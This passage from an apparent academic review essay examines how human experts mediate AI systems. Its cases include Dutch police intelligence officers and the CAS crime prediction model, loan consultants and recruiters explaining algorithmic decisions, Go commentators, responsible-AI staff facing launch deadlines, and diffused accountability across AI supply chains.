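Waardenburg and colleagues explain this outcome by revising Carlile's theory of how knowledge moves between groups. Carlile calls the first section's boundaries of grammar, meaning and politics "syntactic", "semantic" and "pragmatic". A pragmatic boundary arises when one group's new knowledge threatens another group's interests or past work, so the groups have to negotiate changes to what they do.

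Research on brokers had concentrated on semantic boundaries and usually assumed that a broker could understand both sides, as a translator of novels knows two languages. Waardenburg and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for learning algorithms. The intelligence officers could learn about police work by asking the police, but they could not find out why a square had turned red. They could therefore adapt advice to the managers' needs but could not obtain it from the model, so they used their own judgement instead. Trying to translate also hardened the boundary on the model's side, because the officers trusted CAS less the more they tried to explain it.

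This explanation is only partly convincing, because CAS was less opaque than the officers believed. Wendy said that knowing even the three most important variables behind each prediction would have helped. Logistic regression can supply them, because it adds weighted facts about a square into a total, as in the loan example. If the first variable has the weight *b*₁, the value *x*₁ in this square and the average *m*₁ over all squares, then *b*₁(*x*₁ − *m*₁) measures how far that variable moves this square's total above or below the average. A short program could calculate all 47 terms and list the largest three.

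It could also have shown whether CAS predicted burglaries in a place because many had happened there before or because of the population figures, which Fred, another intelligence officer, considered essential to know. In the first case he would suggest sending a patrol, and in the second he would rather warn residents to improve their locks. Suppose that in one square the 28 crime variables add 1.5 to the total and the 19 population variables add 0.2, while in another square these figures are reversed. Both totals are 1.7 above average, so the two squares have the same colour on the map. With separate sums for the crime and population variables, Fred could have seen that he wanted a patrol in the first square and a warning to residents in the second.

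Some variables in such a breakdown overlap, such as the time since the last burglary and the number of burglaries in the last two weeks, so how the model divides the weight between them is partly arbitrary. A large contribution also doesn't show that a variable causes crime. Even so, the officers would have known much more with the breakdown than they did without it.

The dispute about burglary times also fits the theory poorly. The officers had worked out what the model did but still couldn't get anyone to change it. In Carlile's terms, this looks like a pragmatic boundary, with data scientists defending a method they had chosen. The two groups met only about twice a year, and nobody with authority over both seems to have wanted to settle the matter. The way the police were organised therefore probably did as much as the mathematics to keep the officers from understanding CAS.

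### Human advice with a machine's authority

Partway through the fieldwork, the researchers noticed that the intelligence officers were adding more and more of their own judgement to the predictions, and that this paradoxically strengthened other police officers' belief that algorithms are superior to human judgement.

In November 2017, for example, Louisa had to choose which burglary hotspots to show patrol officers. Two were familiar and two were new. She and her colleague Ben picked the new ones because they thought the officers would get bored if the hotspots stayed the same. In June 2018 she added a suspect to a prediction of public nuisance after finding him in the police databases. Some officers at the briefing objected that he was a far more serious criminal and that it was ridiculous to watch him for nuisance. Their commander ended the discussion by saying the information came from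 the intelligence department, so there would surely be a reasonable link.

Patrol officers assumed CAS was too complex for them to question. One called it a monster because it had so many variables. Another, Harry, thought that local officers had their own agendas, while data might show that a different type of crime mattered more. But his colleagues had chosen the places on the slide he received, and perhaps added a suspect, so he was accepting human judgements because they appeared to come from a machine.

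This suggests that the intelligence officers owed part of their influence to CAS even after they had stopped relying on it. If managers had known the advice was only a colleague's opinion, they might have asked more questions about it. But the managers asked few questions of anyone, and short, practical advice might have satisfied them whatever its source.

The study doesn't show whether the officers' advice prevented more crime than the original predictions would have. It also focuses on one station, although intelligence officers from other stations came to similar conclusions at regional and national meetings. The police have since given up CAS, and began phasing it out on 1 December 2025 after an evaluation, according to the entry *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. *Dutch police discontinue controversial crime-predicting algorithm CAS* (NL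 Times, 2026) reports that the police found its operational value unclear because they had set no clear goals or measurable criteria for success. Silent substitution would have made that value even harder to measure. If managers think they are following CAS but are following Wendy's advice instead, comparing crime figures before and after CAS was introduced is a poor test of the model.

### Explaining decisions that experts cannot overrule

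Unlike the Dutch officers, who could delete a prediction they disliked, many experts work for employers that let the AI system decide and leave the experts to explain the decision. *‘Let Me Explain’* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) compares three such groups. Loan consultants at a German bank explained decisions to customers, seed sorters at a biotechnology company explained them to supply chain managers, and recruiters at a consumer goods company explained them to senior managers. All three groups had previously made the decisions themselves. The researchers had each studied one of the organisations, using observation, interviews and documents, before they noticed what the three had in common.

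Mayer and colleagues define authority as an expert's right to issue decisions that clients can be expected to accept. They found that experts tried to rebuild this authority through "explaining practices". Two conditions shaped the result: whether clients regarded the experts' knowledge as unique, and whether experts met clients often enough to learn what the clients needed.

The bank had handed loan decisions to an AI system in 2017. For each refusal, the system gave the consultant a page of short reasons. Sometimes these made no sense to the consultant, as when an applicant with an above-average income and no debts was described as having an "unstable financial situation". The consultants wanted customers to keep seeing them as experts, so they hid the page and made up reasons that sounded more familiar. Mayer and colleagues call this masking. One consultant found it convenient to blame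 new income thresholds on inflation and asked, "How should the customer know?" Another told a customer that his credit history was the problem, and kept insisting on it after the customer said he had no outstanding debts. Most customers applied only once or a few times over several years. They seldom argued, and some planned to try another bank, so the consultants had little reason to change.

The seed sorters also began with masking. They had judged seeds by eye and hand for decades, until a machine took over, using a learned model with X-ray and other images. When managers asked why the machine had rejected a batch, the sorters would mention colour or size, even if the model had not used either. But the managers needed to know which country each batch would suit, so they kept asking questions. The sorters began to study the machine's images and found patterns that might indicate, for instance,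 that some seeds would come up late. They ran small research projects comparing these patterns with field results, and soon held weekly meetings with the managers. Mayer and colleagues call this practice enhancing. The sorters could no longer overrule the machine's decisions, but managers now relied on them to interpret them and used their explanations to answer complaints from buyers.

Recruiters had the opposite problem at first, because senior managers trusted their own business experience more than the recruiters' methods for assessing candidates. The recruiters therefore welcomed the AI system's personality scores and presented them as objective data, a practice that Mayer and colleagues call showcasing. This worked until a manager asked whether a score of 59 was good or bad, heard that it was low, and wanted to know why. The recruiters then spent four months working with the developers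 on a new report, which Mayer and colleagues call calibrating. The report compared each candidate with high- and low-performing employees whom the recruiters had selected, and suggested interview questions about the candidate's weak points. Managers used it eagerly and saw it as neutral, although it contained many of the recruiters' own choices.

| | Clients see the expertise as unique | Frequent contact with the same clients | Explaining practice | Effect on authority |
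|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan consultants | Yes | No | Masking throughout | Weaker |
| Seed sorters | Yes | Yes | Masking, then enhancing | Stronger |
| Recruiters | No | Yes | Showcasing, then calibrating | Stronger, perhaps only for a time |

The pattern is plausible, but three cases can't establish which condition was responsible. No case had clients who both doubted the experts and seldom met them. The bank's customers were also members of the public who could take their business elsewhere, whereas the supply chain managers and senior managers worked for the same company as the experts. The fieldwork ended too early to test the prediction that the recruiters' authority may not last.

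Authority in this sense also has little to do with whether an explanation is true. A customer who accepts a fictitious income threshold submits to the consultant's authority as much as one who accepts the real reason. The refused applicant in the loan example would be worse off with the fictitious reason, since she might spend a year trying to raise her income when the model had rejected her for something else. More persuasive inventions might have preserved the authority of the bank's consultants, who lost it, according to Mayer and colleagues, because their explanations failed to persuade.

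The Dutch officers resemble the recruiters in that both started with low standing and gained influence through regular contact with managers. In both cases, the managers mistook human choices for a machine's output. The loan consultants, by contrast, presented the machine's decision as though it rested on their own expertise.

### Go commentary

Commentators on the board game Go have had longer than most experts to get used to superior machines. The program AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016, and free programs such as KataGo later gave everyone access to play of that quality. In *When AI Becomes Routine*, Kwak (2026) studied how Korean commentators talked about these programs on YouTube from 2016 to 2025. The study uses 609 videos, about 1,900 hours in total, from television broadcasters and from professional players with their own channels. The main sample has 400 videos,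 but only one broadcaster, BadukTV, covers the whole decade.

Kwak transcribed the videos automatically and searched for sentences that named an AI system or referred to its output, such as the estimated chance of winning or a graph of it. In a check of 150 sentences, the search had classified 145 correctly. The search would miss a commentator who took a move from the computer without saying so, so the figures are a lower bound on the computer's role.

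Kwak distinguishes five ways in which commentators present an AI's judgement to the public. They may name the AI, contrast its recommendation with what a human could realistically play, or translate its figures into an account of the game, for example by explaining that Black's chances are rising even though the gap in points is shrinking. These three forms make it clear that the AI is the source, while the other two make this less clear. In interface rendering, the commentator cites a winning percentage or a graph without saying where it comes from. In reportive relay, the commentator uses a Korean verb ending to convey that "it says" to play somewhere, without naming the speaker. Kwak argues that naming the machine gives the audience something to challenge, which a bare percentage may not.

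The central finding is a contrast between what broadcasts show and what people say in them. In 54 recent broadcasts, the graph of winning chances was on screen for an average of about 98 per cent of the time, yet only 2.63 per cent of BadukTV's sentences since 2021 referred to AI or its output. These figures are hard to compare, since a graph can stay on screen for hours while people talk about the players. Kwak finds the makeup of the talk more informative than its amount, and concludes that speakers use the label "AI" less but continue to talk about its figures.

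| BadukTV | Sentences about AI or its output | Of these, sentences naming AI | Sentences naming AI, as a share of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 to 2017 | 0.38% | 76.4% | 0.29% |
| 2018 to 2020 | 1.35% | 44.5% | 0.60% |
| 2021 to 2025 | 2.63% | 53.7% | 1.41% |

The last column, the product of the other two, complicates this conclusion because it shows that commentators on BadukTV named AI almost five times as often in the latest period as in the first. These mentions became a smaller share of all their talk about AI because that talk grew even faster, and the share partly recovered after 2020. The channels that players run themselves give stronger evidence that AI is becoming less visible as a source. There, 71 per cent of the relevant sentences in 2023 and 2024 used only interface terms, compared with 62 per cent for broadcasters since 2021. These players may point to a move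 that the computer suggests and say only that it looks good, so viewers can't tell whose judgement they are hearing.

In Go, it is unusually easy for commentators to present AI evaluations without naming the AI. All the information is on the board, programs evaluate positions almost perfectly, a bad explanation harms nobody, and the audience already assumes that the commentary relies on AI. Viewers can also see the graph, and some consult their own programs. In a small sample of live chats, they discussed AI even when the commentator had cited its figures without naming it. A Go commentator is therefore much easier to bypass than a Dutch intelligence officer was. The study doesn't measure influence over viewers, and Kwak offers only untested expectations about fields such as medicine and finance, where AI is less reliable and errors do more harm.

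### When the intermediary understands the model

The Dutch intelligence officers neither built nor adapted CAS, and the loan consultants only typed in their customers' data. One could object that these people are not AI experts, so their influence is weak evidence of how much influence experts have. If intermediaries substitute their own judgement because they can't understand the model, experts who do understand it should not need to do so.

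The seed sorters' experience partly supports this objection. They stopped inventing reasons once they had learned to read the machine's images, and they didn't have to become programmers to do it. Their knowledge was partial, since matching a pattern in an image to late growth doesn't reveal exactly how the model used that pattern. But they could test their readings by checking whether the seeds came up on time. The managers' questions gave them a reason to keep learning.

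But an expert who understands the model doesn't have to share that understanding. Suppose the bank's data scientist finds that a refusal rests mainly on a short credit history and slightly on one missed payment. She can give the loan officer both reasons or only the missed payment, which sounds more like the applicant's own fault. Either answer is true, and the officer can't tell what she has left out. Dutch police managers could compare advice about drunk drivers with their own experience of weekend nights. A loan officer has no such experience of model weights, so in this respect the real expert is harder to check than the intelligence officers were.

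A data scientist already has influence over users through her explanations, and she gains more if she can also change the model. The intelligence officers found a questionable rule about burglary times and had to ask others to correct it. A data scientist with access to the program could change the rule herself, and the users might never know there had been a choice.

Technology companies increasingly place people with this kind of knowledge inside their clients' organisations. These forward-deployed engineers help clients find uses for AI and fit it into existing work. eWeek's *Why Forward-Deployed Engineers Are in High Demand* reports that the data company Palantir popularised the role and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere have been rapidly expanding such teams. PYMNTS's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Emerge as One of AI's Fastest-Growing Jobs* cites the Financial Times as reporting that monthly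 job listings rose by more than 800 per cent between January and September 2025. The occupation is clearly growing, though an increase of that size can start from a small number of listings.

*Forward Deployed Engineers and the Future of AI Engineering*, an opinion piece from an employer of such engineers, describes work much like brokerage. The engineers find out what the client needs, help decide which projects come first, explain the technology and object to unrealistic requests. Unlike brokers in the strict sense, they belong to one of the two sides. An engineer whose employer sells the model has an interest in the client finding more uses for it, and she may also be the person who tells the client what counts as realistic. Her advice may still be good, and she probably knows the model's weaknesses better than anyone else on site. But these sources only describe what the job involves.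 Showing how much influence the engineers gain would take something like the Dutch fieldwork, with a researcher present when the engineer and the client disagree.

Similar relationships may be developing in science. In its abstract, *Between User and Developer*, a 2026 conference paper, rejects the division between developers who build models and scientists who merely use them. It argues that much of what scientists call development consists of connecting and recombining components from commercial platforms, and that authority then shifts towards people who can run evaluations, manage the connections to the platforms and produce documents that withstand scrutiny. Subject specialists have to agree with them anew on who may certify a result as reliable. The abstract presents these claims as propositions and reports no data, so they are hypotheses. They suggest that experts gain influence by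 choosing tests as well as by explaining a model's output, because the choice of test helps to determine what counts as a working system.

A client can reduce its dependence by learning to do the intermediary's work. The consultancy Forrester, in *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention*, recommends that companies gradually replace the provider's engineers with their own staff. This would remove the conflict of interest with the seller, but it would not by itself help the loan officer, who would depend on a colleague's account of the model instead of a supplier's. Managers in the Dutch police still didn't know whose advice they were taking, even though the police had built the model and trained the brokers in-house.

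## Experts as employees with limited say over what is built

The third account holds that an expert's place in the organisation, more than her technical knowledge, determines what she can do. A bank's data scientist, for example, may be able to steer a loan officer who depends on her explanations by choosing which reasons to pass on, but she may be unable to delay a new model by a week because someone else sets the launch date. Orr and Davis's participants also said that others set the purpose of their work, but they thought their knowledge protected their choice of methods. On the third account, they may lose even that freedom if it interferes with a release.

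Most of the evidence comes from interviews with responsible-AI staff, who work between the teams that build a product, the executives who pay for it, the lawyers who interpret the rules and the people it may harm. Many of these staff are engineers, so they should be able to change a product if technical knowledge were enough to do so.

### Whose job it is

Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd called people with this task "ethics owners" in *Owning Ethics* (2019). According to *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), that essay identifies three corporate beliefs that conflict with ethics work: technological solutionism, meritocracy and market fundamentalism. Roughly, these are the beliefs that social problems have technical solutions, that the most capable people are already in charge, and that the market shows which products are good. A specialist who tells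 a successful team to abandon a profitable product contradicts all three.

Varanasi and Goyal (2023), in *It is currently hodgepodge*, understand ethics owners as people with clearly defined duties for which their employers give them credit. Many of the 23 practitioners they interviewed between April and June 2022 had no such position. The interviewees came from 10 organisations and included engineers, designers, product managers and policy advisers. One product manager in the energy sector had joined a team that didn't take responsible AI seriously, and took on the extra work when a legal requirement seemed to be coming because nobody else wanted it. Two participants said that people had given up such duties because they could not combine them with their own jobs.

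This arrangement was already common in late 2019, when Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people in 19 organisations, most of them in the United States, for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). Eleven did their responsible-AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and fourteen worked on it alone. Volunteers had trouble presenting the work in their performance evaluations. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use.

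By 2023, more companies had dedicated responsible AI teams, but these teams did not necessarily have authority. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and online seminars. They call these staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because they have to change an organisation by persuasion and can't give orders. Product teams were mostly friendly, but Dave (all names are pseudonyms) would still find out who had influence on a team before he presented his results. Kate rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help make a better product. This is translation, as in the Dutch police station, but the translator is in a weaker position. Police managers followed advice without asking where it came from, whereas product teams could ignore Kate's.

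For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 professionals in the United States between February and July 2023. All worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at one of eight technology companies. They could find and measure problems fairly freely, but product teams decided whether to fix them. Most of the ethics work that survived served legal compliance, product quality or the management of a public crisis. The title plays on "minimum viable product", a first version with just enough functions to release.

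Seniority partly explains how much say experts have. Several people told Rakova et al. that colleagues listened to their concerns because they held senior positions, and a data scientist who volunteered said that more senior people made the decisions. But ten of the 26 participants in *Minimum Viable Ethics* were product or project managers, and product managers usually make the final decision. One participant recalled an ethics team that had product managers, engineers and designers but no product, so it had to search the company for products to work on. The team lacked control over a budget and a schedule, and promoting its members would not necessarily have given it that control.

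Some staff thought their say should be limited. An applied scientist was frustrated when product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but told Ahlawat and colleagues that product managers were the right people to decide because they also had to consider cost and benefits to users. This resembles the deference to clients in the Australian interviews. Such deference may be a considered view about who should decide or a way of living with decisions one can't change, and it is hard to tell which from an interview.

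### Deadlines and late involvement

Launch dates limit experts' say most directly. Participants in the study by Ali and colleagues said that company leaders set these dates with investors in mind, and product managers then decide how to use the time. Sam, who had left a large technology company for a non-profit organisation, found that teams at the company had to get to launch but were not hostile. An applied scientist whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had three months to help with a major product and remembered being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

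Product teams in that study usually planned in periods of two weeks to three months. Work that takes longer, such as building a new dataset, competes in every period with features the team can finish within it, and a manager can keep postponing the dataset without ever deciding against it.

Specialists who arrive late can also propose fewer remedies. In the loan example, Model B needs records of rent and electricity payments. If the responsible-AI specialist joins while the team is choosing its data, she can ask for those records. If she first sees the project when Model A is ready, building Model B would mean collecting data, training and testing again. She will probably ask for a smaller change, perhaps that a loan officer review refused applicants with short credit histories. An engineer in *Minimum Viable Ethics* concentrated on fixes that teams could still apply at the end, because that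 was when teams nearly always thought about responsible AI. This was sensible in each case, but it may also have made it easier for product teams to leave responsible AI until the end.

Late fixes can be crude. Before publicly demonstrating some important products, one company introduced a blocklist of content that its systems had to suppress, and the blocklist broke other systems in the company.

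Gabriel, an ethics specialist with a background in philosophy, asked Ali and colleagues why teams went to ethics review so late. They answer that companies keep ethics work separate from making products because that work responds to outside pressure. Ahlawat and colleagues also report simpler reasons. A manager told them that product teams sometimes kept release dates secret. Another participant could not access the version of a product that customers would use, and had to write programs to collect data from it as an outsider might.

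Several participants told Ali and colleagues about good experiences with products they had reviewed early in the design. Earlier involvement probably helps, but it may not be the only reason these reviews went well. Product teams that invite a specialist at the start are likely to be those that already care about her advice, and they might have listened to her later as well.

### Metrics that miss prevented harm

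A product team can count new users at the end of a quarter but not the people a cancelled feature would have harmed. James, a doctoral student, had interned at a company that depended on keeping users active. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving certain activity alone than by slowing it down. He told Ali and colleagues that he never saw strong enough evidence of this.

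A calculation for the bank shows why such evidence is hard to get. Suppose that a month's delay to correct the model costs 200,000, and that without the correction there is a 5 per cent chance of a discrimination case costing 10 million. The expected loss from launching on time is 0.05 × 10,000,000 = 500,000, so the delay is worthwhile if it removes the risk. But if the bank delays, its accounts will show a loss of 200,000 and no case, just as they would if the warning had been mistaken.

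Experience corrects this only slowly. If the bank makes 20 independent launches, each with a 5 per cent risk, and ignores the warning every time, the chance that nothing happens is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. A manager who has seen 20 launches without an incident may sincerely conclude that the specialists exaggerate. The specialists have no good reply, because nobody knows that the true risk is 5 per cent, and if it were 1 per cent, the delay would be a bad investment.

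The same difficulty affects careers. A product manager evaluated on revenue or monthly users gains little from a delay, and the specialist who asked for the delay has no result to show in her own evaluation. One participant in *Minimum Viable Ethics* contrasted the case for ethics work with a promise to raise the company's main metric by 20 per cent by a certain quarter.

Specialists tried to produce their own numbers. When one of them introduced engineers to software that compares a model's performance across demographic groups, the engineers asked whether they had to reach 80 per cent or 85. Ali and colleagues note that such questions often had no clear answer or legal standard. A required figure would have helped, whatever its philosophical merits. In the loan example, the board's four-fifths rule excluded Model A, so nobody had to persuade a product manager. Without that rule, the specialist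 could report approval rates of 80 and 40 per cent, but the manager could reply that the mandate allowed those rates.

Staff therefore looked for cases in which the ethical change also improved the product. There were probably more of these than product teams expected. Dave often encountered the fear that fairness work would make models less accurate, but in his experience it did not. The method fails when the two aims conflict or when few people are affected. An engineer told Ahlawat and colleagues about a project to promote local civic content. The product team resisted it because such content was too small a part of the platform to affect its main goals. At the bank, immigrants make up half the applicants, so a better model for them could bring in noticeable business. If a group made up only 1 per cent of applicants, each person could suffer just as much, but the effect on the bank's figures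 would be hardly noticeable.

### Sponsors, reorganisations and dismissals

Responsible-AI staff seldom control a product, so they need support from someone who does, or who outranks the people who do. Participants at several companies told Ahlawat and colleagues that a particular executive's support had brought them money and staff, and had sometimes decided a dispute with a product team. But Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would defend the team when it got in the way of a launch.

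Executives may also not see the need for ethics review. Siva, a director at a large company, bristled when the interviewer asked whether he had ever consulted the company's fairness team. He said that a small team could not keep auditing everything, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Siva had a point about the team's size, but that made it more important to decide which products the team should examine. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. Such a small, informal sample proves little, but it suggests that some teams were almost unknown to the people they needed to persuade.

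Reorganisation can undo what a specialist has achieved through personal contacts. Technology companies often rearrange their teams to react quickly when their plans change. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and couldn't find out which projects others had tried before him. An engineer who moves to another team takes her knowledge of the software with her. Dave's knowledge of who has influence on a team becomes useless when the company breaks up the team.

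Experts who raise problems under these conditions take a personal risk. Sam said that calling loudly for more caution was risky because the process made no provision for it. Dave had started his company's ethics work but left because he expected to discover a problem just before or after a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. Ali and colleagues argue that these risks are greater for people from marginalised groups, who may feel a stronger duty to speak because they have experienced discrimination. Many participants mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google was widely reported in 2020. The interviews make the argument credible, but 25 people are too few to compare how often different groups suffer for speaking out.

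Fear also affects who agrees to talk to researchers. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 professionals, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements, legal advice or worries about privacy. Those who did talk may have been unusually dissatisfied or unusually secure, so the sample could be biased in either direction.

Several participants interviewed by Rakova and colleagues had left their organisations by October 2020, less than a year after the interviews. Several of those in *Minimum Viable Ethics* lost their jobs shortly before or after their interviews. One company dismissed a senior ethics employee and informally asked somebody else to continue part of the work as a volunteer, which put the company back where many organisations had been in 2019.

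The studies don't name the companies, so readers can't trace what happened to each team, but well-known cases fit the pattern. Rumman Chowdhury, one of Rakova's co-authors, later led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team. She and nearly all of her team lost their jobs in November 2022, when Elon Musk cut the company's staff. Microsoft dismissed its ethics and society team in early 2023 but kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets internal rules. These cases show that an ethics team had little protection when savings were needed, though not that managers singled out critics, since technology companies were then dismissing people in many departments.

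### The same limits in anti-trafficking work

The interviews in the four studies of technology companies had ended by July 2023. Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviews about anti-trafficking systems ended in February 2026, and their preprint is dated November 2026. They found that acting on an ethical concern depended on time and money, experience of more than one professional setting, and a mandate from an organisation that would keep supporting the work.

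B's team could spend a long time on fieldwork for its screening tool because the team belonged to a research institute, which B called a "luxury". The tool survived the team's later move to another institution because a partner organisation took responsibility for it. F, who had worked in civil society and later gained technical training, had seen other tools fall out of use when staff left. K, who built systems for police and border agencies, objected that prioritising only women and children meant a man could never count as highly vulnerable. K proposed a different model, but few people took it up.

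Profit can't be the only reason experts fail to get their judgements into a system. Even a non-profit project has to satisfy someone, and participant I remarked that its customer is the donor rather than the beneficiary. The study can't show whether responsible-AI staff at large companies have gained or lost authority since 2023. Most of its participants developed or studied systems for one specialised purpose, in settings as different as a police investigation and a chatbot for victims, and few had a product launch schedule like a large company's. Do-Ngoc and Carmel also had only their participants' accounts, so they could not check whether K's model failed for lack of authority or because users had good reasons to reject it.

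### Reviews and launch gates

A company can make a specialist's findings count without making her powerful. It can require every team to have a review before releasing a product, so that the team has to come to her. This launch gate would remedy several of the weaknesses above, because it does not depend on friendship with the product manager and can survive a reorganisation.

Some companies in *Minimum Viable Ethics* had introduced reviews for possible harms before product release. These were voluntary at first, and one participant remembered "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part. They later became compulsory with support from leaders, alongside existing checks on privacy, security and accessibility. Product teams had to submit risk assessments and test results. Reviewers could require essential changes before release and allow more time for other changes. Senior leaders sometimes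 read the documents closely enough to notice possible cherry-picking. Because teams knew the review was coming, they had to think about possible harms beforehand.

Authority can also come from a mandate. G worked with data on trafficking victims in a protection unit of an international organisation, and the unit did not give law enforcement information about the people it assisted. Do-Ngoc and Carmel point out that the mandate made this refusal legitimate, whereas others might have had to defend such a refusal. The law works similarly inside companies. One person interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues said that a single lawyer declaring something a legal requirement overrides any amount of disagreement among executives. The lawyer may well rank below those executives. This is good evidence that rank alone doesn't determine what happens, although the lawyer's power comes from a legislature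 that the company can't ignore.

Even without a new rule, the same staff had more say during a crisis. When a product was attracting bad publicity or a platform faced an election, product teams let them make changes that they normally had to negotiate. This was because delay had become worse for the company than action, not because the staff's knowledge or rank had changed. Their power was temporary, although one engineer turned an emergency measure for sensitive content into a broader project.

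Evidence also suggests that adding a formal check before release may not change who makes the final decision. The applied scientist who had three months to do his or her best worked at a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures. That scientist's team wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs of a generative AI product because people might misuse them. The product team refused to do so for a feature it considered important to sales, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system. The ethics specialists had gained some bargaining power, although the product team still decided when to stop negotiating. Another company built a fairness measure into the platform on which engineers test product changes. A participant there said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

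Formal procedures can also reduce an expert's discretion. An engineer told Varanasi and Goyal that decisions about a model's values probably happened "above my pay grade" and that only the implementation remained by the time the project arrived. Companies that directed the work from the top gave teams clear support for values central to their business, such as trust, but little room to ask whether a particular model raised different concerns. Central advisory teams did not always solve this problem. A manager who ran such a programme said that some product teams came with a list of possible harms, others came only because someone had sent them, and some that needed help didn't know whom to ask.

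Legal requirements narrow the work in a similar way. A participant in *Minimum Viable Ethics* had worked on transparency and explanations until the team turned to compliance, and felt that the team now served the company rather than the people using its products. Ahlawat and colleagues compare this with the legal scholar Ari Waldman's account of privacy law, in which companies produced extensive documentation but protected people poorly. If regulators accept the documents as proof of compliance, the company has helped define the duty it claims to have met. Ahlawat and colleagues therefore recommend that laws set specific standards as well as procedures.

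A review that could stop a product would be harder to reduce to paperwork. Rakova and colleagues presented their early results at a workshop, where 13 groups of four to six people discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to the board, to have a veto that no other consideration could overrule. The participants had chosen to attend a workshop on responsible AI, so their support for a veto isn't surprising. Their proposal would also give a great deal of power to whoever used the veto first. A single employee at the bank could stop Model A even if everyone else had good reason to think it better than the system it replaced.

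Companies could measure whether weaker reviews change products. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often a product update exceeds a threshold for bias and goes ahead anyway. If 40 of 200 updates exceeded the threshold and the company approved 38 of those 40, the review would seem to stop almost nothing. But the other 160 could include updates that teams had corrected because they expected the review, so the company would also need a record of what teams changed before submitting their work. The interviews contain examples of both kinds of outcome, but no such counts.

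## Experts as people who pass responsibility along

A launch review catches a harmful product only if someone involved thinks the harm is theirs to deal with. According to the fourth account, AI experts have learned to see themselves as one link in a chain and to expect someone before or after them to deal with it. Each may be sincere, and may even be right about how little they contributed. But if everyone in the chain thinks this way, the product reaches the public before anyone has asked what it will do there.

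### Building from other people's parts

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, trace this attitude to the way engineers build software. They interviewed 27 people with AI expertise in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, most of them for about an hour. The participants included employees of eight companies, from small startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, along with four university researchers and seven open-source contributors. All but one identified as men. Widder and Nafus found participants through public email addresses, their own contacts, paid services and referrals, so the sample doesn't represent the industry.

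Since the 1970s, software engineers have divided large programs into modules, self-contained parts that other programmers can use without knowing how they work inside. Nobody could build a large system if they had to understand all of it. Widder and Nafus argue that engineers have come to think about people in the same way, treating whatever lies outside their own module as somebody else's concern, including anyone the finished product might hurt.

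Participants whose work was furthest from any particular use were the most likely to call technology neutral. An academic who had developed a general way to optimise models said its possible applications were endless. He saw no danger in it beyond the ways that machine learning in general can be abused. Another participant compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, which a customer then uses to make gun barrels. This comparison put him further from the weapon than R20 in the Australian study, who had compared himself to a gun maker.

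Further along, an engineer assembled existing open-source components into demonstrations of machine translation. He didn't take full responsibility for the framework, because others had built it. He didn't think it was his job to correct biased translations either, because any engineer who used his work would know about bias, and the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. A technical lead whose company sold virtual-reality services to defence clients worked much closer to the users, but he was still glad that programme managers acted as a buffer and said he shouldn't be involved in conversations with customers.

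So at every point in the chain that Widder and Nafus studied, participants placed responsibility somewhere else. Widder and Nafus did not think they were making excuses. The translation engineer began his interview by apologising that his project was too simple to be useful for ethics research.

Suppose the bank in the loan example chooses Model B, which relies on rent and electricity payments, and buys a program that matches applicants to their payment records. The program finds the records of 95 per cent of settled residents but only 70 per cent of recent immigrants, and leaves a blank when it finds nothing. Model B treats a blank as a failure to pay, so the bank refuses the loan. If matching fails equally often for good and bad applicants, the bank refuses 84 of the 280 immigrants it would have approved with complete records. That leaves 196, four fewer than under Model A, which the bank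 rejected because it was hard on immigrants. Settled residents lose only 16 of their 320 approvals.

The supplier's engineers can truthfully say that their program finds 82.5 per cent of the records, as the contract required, and the data scientist can truthfully say that she tested Model B on complete records and that it worked. The harm comes from combining the two parts, and neither team was assigned the combination. The bank would notice that it had approved 500 people instead of 600, but it couldn't tell why from the total.

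Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) that AI supply chains lack the modularity of conventional ones. This is compatible with Widder and Nafus's findings, which concern how engineers think about the parts rather than how well the parts separate. But it makes the engineers' habit look worse, because they are then relying on a separation that doesn't exist. Hopkins and colleagues also describe a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make it hard to find where a failure began and each participant can plausibly blame another.

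### How far the dependence extends

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, tried to find out which organisations depend on which. They started with 36 providers of large models and searched Google month by month for news articles, press releases and company blogs published since November 2022. They then used a language model to extract the relationships described in these documents. By October 2026 they had over 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations. They dropped organisations that appeared fewer than three times, which left about 4,500.

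These figures show that dependence is widespread, but not how long a typical chain is. Cen and colleagues also count investments, partnerships and even competition as relationships, so two organisations linked on the map may never have exchanged software. In other respects the map understates dependence, because it is densest around the large model providers and omits private deals. A bank that privately bought a matching program would probably not appear on it.

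Some of the links form loops, for example when a company uses its customers' data to improve the model it supplies to them. A loop has no clear upstream or downstream, and an expert who leaves a problem for whoever comes next may eventually get it back.

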